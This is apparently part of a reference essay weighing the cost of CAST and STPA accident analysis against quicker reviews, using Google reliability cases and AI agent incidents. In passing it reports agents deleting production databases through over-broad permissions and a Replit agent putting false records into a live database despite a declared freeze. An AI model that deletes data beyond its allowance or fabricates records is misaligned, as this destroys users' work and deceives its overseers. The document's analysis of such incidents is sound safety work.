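| It effectively analyses organisational issues | 5.0 |
| An analysis takes an acceptable amount of time | 4.3 |
| The diagram is a useful way to communicate | 3.8 |
| I had enough training to use it effectively | 2.7 |
| It is easy to use | 2.5 |
| It effectively describes the timeline of an accident | 2.5 |
| It is easy to understand | 2.3 |

The surprisingly favourable rating for time is hard to trust, because only three of the six trainees completed the last stage, which covers how the system had changed over time. One never drew a control structure. Only one listed company management as part of the system, and that trainee didn't analyse it. In two hours, these beginners mostly covered the workers and equipment nearest the accident, which a quicker method would also have covered. A company that cuts CAST short to save money will probably lose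 the findings it chose CAST for.

The trainees' main complaint about the output was that the control structure had no timeline. This was partly due to the experiment's setup, since Underwood had told them to skip the timeline step because their teams had already drawn one. But when he reminded them that CAST includes a timeline, they still wanted it in the diagram. Two said they would be disinclined to use the method again.

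All of this comes from first attempts by people who had gathered their evidence before choosing a method, and so had collected little about the organisations involved. The trial is good evidence that CAST is hard to learn, but it didn't measure how much effort the same people would need for a tenth analysis.

### Teams that found it affordable

Better teaching might remove some of the difficulty. *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* (Wong, 2021) describes seven improvements for beginners, including templates, reference materials and changes to the method and training. A hospital safety team then analysed one incident without expert guidance. The team found unsafe decisions by departmental managers, and the reasons for them, as well as mistakes by frontline staff. Wong judged the analysis at least comparable to those by other beginners, who had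 more training and spent more time.

However, the team's confidence in its own abilities hardly changed. A team that doubts its analysis will find it harder to persuade a manager to pay for the remedies. The result also comes from a single incident, and Nancy Leveson was one of Wong's supervisors, so an independent replication would be valuable.

A participant in a European accident-analysis exercise had a similar experience. In notes published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the participant writes that CAST "seemed easy" after Tripod, a method that traces failed barriers back to latent failures. CAST needed no special software and left more room for recommendations about organisations. But whichever method came second would probably have seemed easier, and the participant was unsure by the end of the notes whether they had done the CAST analysis correctly.

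The evidence closest to an AI company's situation comes from Google. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) reports that Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, have used CAST for three years. Its example is a Google Maps update that used city names from the US Census and introduced wrong labels, such as "Indianapolis city (balance)", in six states.

Google's original root-cause analysis found that the evaluation tool couldn't detect incorrect city names and that the import policy didn't specify which states to sample. Barroso then used CAST to ask why the import team had trusted its policy. Earlier datasets had been equally good in every state, and this was the team's first import of Census data with city names, so the team had never seen a problem confined to a few states.

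The clearest gain from CAST concerned how the data was repaired. Staff had corrected names by hand while engineers were rolling back the whole dataset, and the two fixes conflicted. In a 2025 version of the talk, Barroso shows that the root-cause analysis had recorded this conflict but its improvement plan covered only the tool and the evaluation. The CAST plan added incident response. Barroso's broader claim that root-cause analysis is "technical only" goes too far, because one of the original analysis's seven remedies was an organisational change: a new team to review important datasets.

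Barroso doesn't say how many hours CAST takes, and he describes it as Google's method for major incidents, so his experience doesn't show that it is worth using on minor ones. No reliability engineer seems to have published an account of trying CAST and giving it up, but people rarely write or speak publicly about methods they have abandoned.

### Fewer investigations, in more depth

The post on Entropic Thoughts accepts that CAST takes a lot of work and proposes using it less often. It argues that a thorough analysis reveals factors common to many accidents, so a company can study fewer accidents and still prevent more.

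This is plausible for AI agents because so many sessions run through the same harness. A finding that the harness can't enforce a freeze applies to every customer who has declared one. The reply is weaker as an argument about saving money, because a CAST investigation saves hours only if the company stops reviewing the other incidents or reviews them more quickly. It can't ignore them altogether, because a single investigation can't show how often a problem recurs. The company also has to pick the right incident to study, and picking the one with the largest loss is a poor way to choose.

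### One control structure for many incidents

Investigators can also analyse similar incidents together. Leveson and several colleagues did this with 30 adverse events in heart surgery. Investigators then draw the control structure once and add only what was different about each further incident.

This approach suits agents better than surgeons. Twenty unwanted deletions on one platform may involve the same harness, documentation and database permission, and differ only in the user and the request. Grouping them also helps rule out wrong explanations. If investigators suspect that agents delete files after misreading an empty query, but only two of the 20 logs contain an empty query, that misreading can explain at most two of the deletions.

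Such a count can also overstate a factor's role. A factor present in all 20 incidents may also be present in every harmless session, as Replit's shared database presumably was. To tell whether the factor contributed, investigators would need to compare the incidents with a sample of ordinary sessions or replay them with the factor removed.

Poor records are the larger obstacle. Underwood and Waterson note that many accident databases have categories only for events close to the accident, so they leave out the information a systemic analysis needs. If a company's short reviews record only "agent deleted file, user restored it", combining 20 of them won't reveal who approved the agent's permission.

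### A control structure drawn before the accident

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the forward-looking counterpart of CAST. Engineers draw the control structure while designing a system, then work out which commands would be unsafe and how each could come about. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that investigators could start a CAST analysis quickly after a serious incident by reusing this material.

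Analyzing some of Google's most complex systems took "engineer-weeks of work per analysis", according to a USENIX article by Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss. They consider this relatively little effort because the analyses revealed hundreds of ways things could go wrong before they did. Google first used STPA in 2020, according to slides USENIX published in 2025, and engineers found additional problems when they applied it to past incidents.

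A Google outage in 2021 shows how such a diagram would help an investigator. One of Google's automated systems reduces the computing quota of services that don't use all of theirs. It received an incorrect figure for a critical service and scheduled a cut that would leave the service with far less than it needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody was notified and the cut went ahead. An investigator with a control structure would see an arrow for the cut but none for the notice. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that feedback in Google's systems is often less well understood than control.

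Reuse moves the work earlier but doesn't remove it. A company that would have done STPA anyway has less work to do for CAST, but a start-up that does STPA only to prepare for minor incidents spends several weeks to save several days. In advice published by Red Hat, a reliability engineer suggests that companies without a control structure begin with an abstract, high-level one. That might be enough for a shared permission.

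An old diagram can also be wrong. Kroll and colleagues point out that an analysis is valid only within the scope it sets. If Replit had drawn a control structure when its customers were mostly building prototypes, it might have omitted live business records. An investigator should therefore treat the inherited diagram as a possible contributor to the loss.

### Drafts by a language model

A language model could read thousands of lines of logs, draft a timeline and propose a control structure in minutes, which would address the complaint that CAST takes too many hours. Researchers have already tried using ChatGPT for STPA. The difficulty is deciding who or what should check the model's analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is about language models that carry out hazard analysis and validate their own results.

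No one seems to have published a measurement of how often a model errs when it drafts a CAST analysis. The nearest evidence comes from the independent Hugging Face investigation, which could not rule out that the model used to analyse the records had misled the investigators. A model that checks its own draft may also repeat its mistakes, for the same reason that Lemkin's two written rules probably failed together.

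A language model drafting a CAST analysis can write convincing but unsupported entries in many places, such as an account of what a manager believed when nobody has interviewed that manager. Such an entry would look just like one based on evidence. If a draft has 100 entries and an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each against a log or with a person, checking takes 25 hours, which could easily be more time than the model saved in drafting.

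Models are therefore most useful for the parts that somebody can check quickly, such as a timeline in which every line links to a timestamped log entry, or a list of everyone who received a particular alert. Explanations of why people acted as they did should come from those people.

### What makes an incident small

Suppose an agent deletes a test file, and the user restores it in a minute. Later, another agent on the same platform deletes a customer's production database. If both agents had permission to delete anything in the account, the difference in loss is mostly luck. An investigator who allocates effort by loss would write one sentence about the test file and spend a month on the database, even though investigating the first deletion could have prevented the second.

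The records of invented people in Lemkin's database were such an opportunity. Google's quota system was in a dangerous state for weeks while users had no problems. At PocketOS, the token the agent used to delete the database would have had the same permissions if the agent had used it only to remove a web domain.

A better measure is the worst loss that the same permission allowed. One can imagine any incident ending in disaster, so a workable limit is to count only losses that could have followed without anything else failing. By that standard, deleting a test file is a small incident if the agent could write only to a test folder, but a large one if a different file name in the same command would have destroyed live records.

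### Twenty incidents and one shared analysis

The calculation below compares 20 short reviews with one shared CAST. All the figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

- In one year a company has 20 minor incidents in which agents deleted something through the same permission.
- A short review takes three person-hours, so 20 reviews take 60.
- A shared CAST takes 150 person-hours, plus half an hour per incident to record the facts, making 160. For comparison, adding STAMP to the finished insulin investigation took up to 109.
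- An hour of staff time costs $100.
- The additional remedies that CAST recommends cost $15,000 to build.

CAST therefore takes 100 more hours, which cost $10,000, and the additional remedies bring the total to $25,000. It pays for itself if it reduces the expected loss by more than that. The expected loss is the chance of a serious deletion in the next year, allowing for any effect of the short reviews, multiplied by what the deletion would cost.

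| Chance of a serious deletion | Cost if it happens | Expected loss | Reduction needed to cover the extra hours | Reduction needed to cover hours and remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5% | $500,000 | $25,000 | 40% | 100% |
| 20% | $500,000 | $100,000 | 10% | 25% |

In the middle row, CAST would have to cut the chance of a serious deletion from 5 per cent to 3 per cent to justify the hours alone. To justify the remedies as well, it would have to cut the chance to zero, which no investigation can guarantee. In the last row, a cut from 20 per cent to 15 per cent would justify both. The remedies affect the result more than the hours do, although the objection is usually about the hours.

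The table counts only one year of benefit. If the remedies worked equally well for two years, the required reductions would halve. The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody knows. According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson regards such probabilities as unknowable, and a company with 20 harmless deletions has little basis for choosing between 5 per cent and 20 per cent. The calculation can still rule CAST out, since the first row would fail on almost any estimate.

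An intermediate option is for an engineer to spend four hours, at a cost of $400, sorting the 20 short reviews by the permission each agent had used. That would probably reveal the shared permission, and removing it might eliminate most of the expected loss. CAST could still uncover other problems, such as why the company kept giving agents permissions they didn't need, but for many small companies that wouldn't be worth $10,000. The sorting works only if each review recorded the permission, so every review form should have a line for it.

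### A rule for choosing a method

The following rule is this reference's own untested proposal. It uses three facts about an incident: the potential loss, measured by what the permission allowed; whether the same control has failed before; and how many organisations would have to change something. "Serious" means a loss that the company or its customers could not reverse within a working day, though each company should set its own threshold.

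| Potential loss | Recurrence and organisations | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | First or second time | A five whys with branches, copied to any other organisation concerned |
| Minor | Third time or more | One root-cause analysis of the whole group |
| Serious | First time, and one organisation can fix it | Root-cause analysis with a table of defences |
| Serious | It has happened before, or two or more organisations would have to act | CAST, covering all the related incidents |

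The company should remove any dangerous access before it starts the analysis, whichever row applies. The Replit deletion belongs in the last row on both grounds, because the agent had already put false records into the live database and the remedies might have involved Anthropic as well as Replit. The PocketOS incident belongs there too, because Cursor, Railway and PocketOS all had something to change. A test file deleted by an agent confined to a test folder belongs in the first row.

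Recurrence matters because a repeated failure suggests that an earlier, shorter review missed something. The number of organisations also matters because when several are involved, as with Irregular's customers, none can see the whole problem from its own records.

The rule recommends CAST most strongly when several organisations are involved, but that is also when investigators have the most trouble getting interviews and logs. A company can reduce this problem by agreeing with its suppliers in advance on which records each will keep and who will answer questions after an incident.
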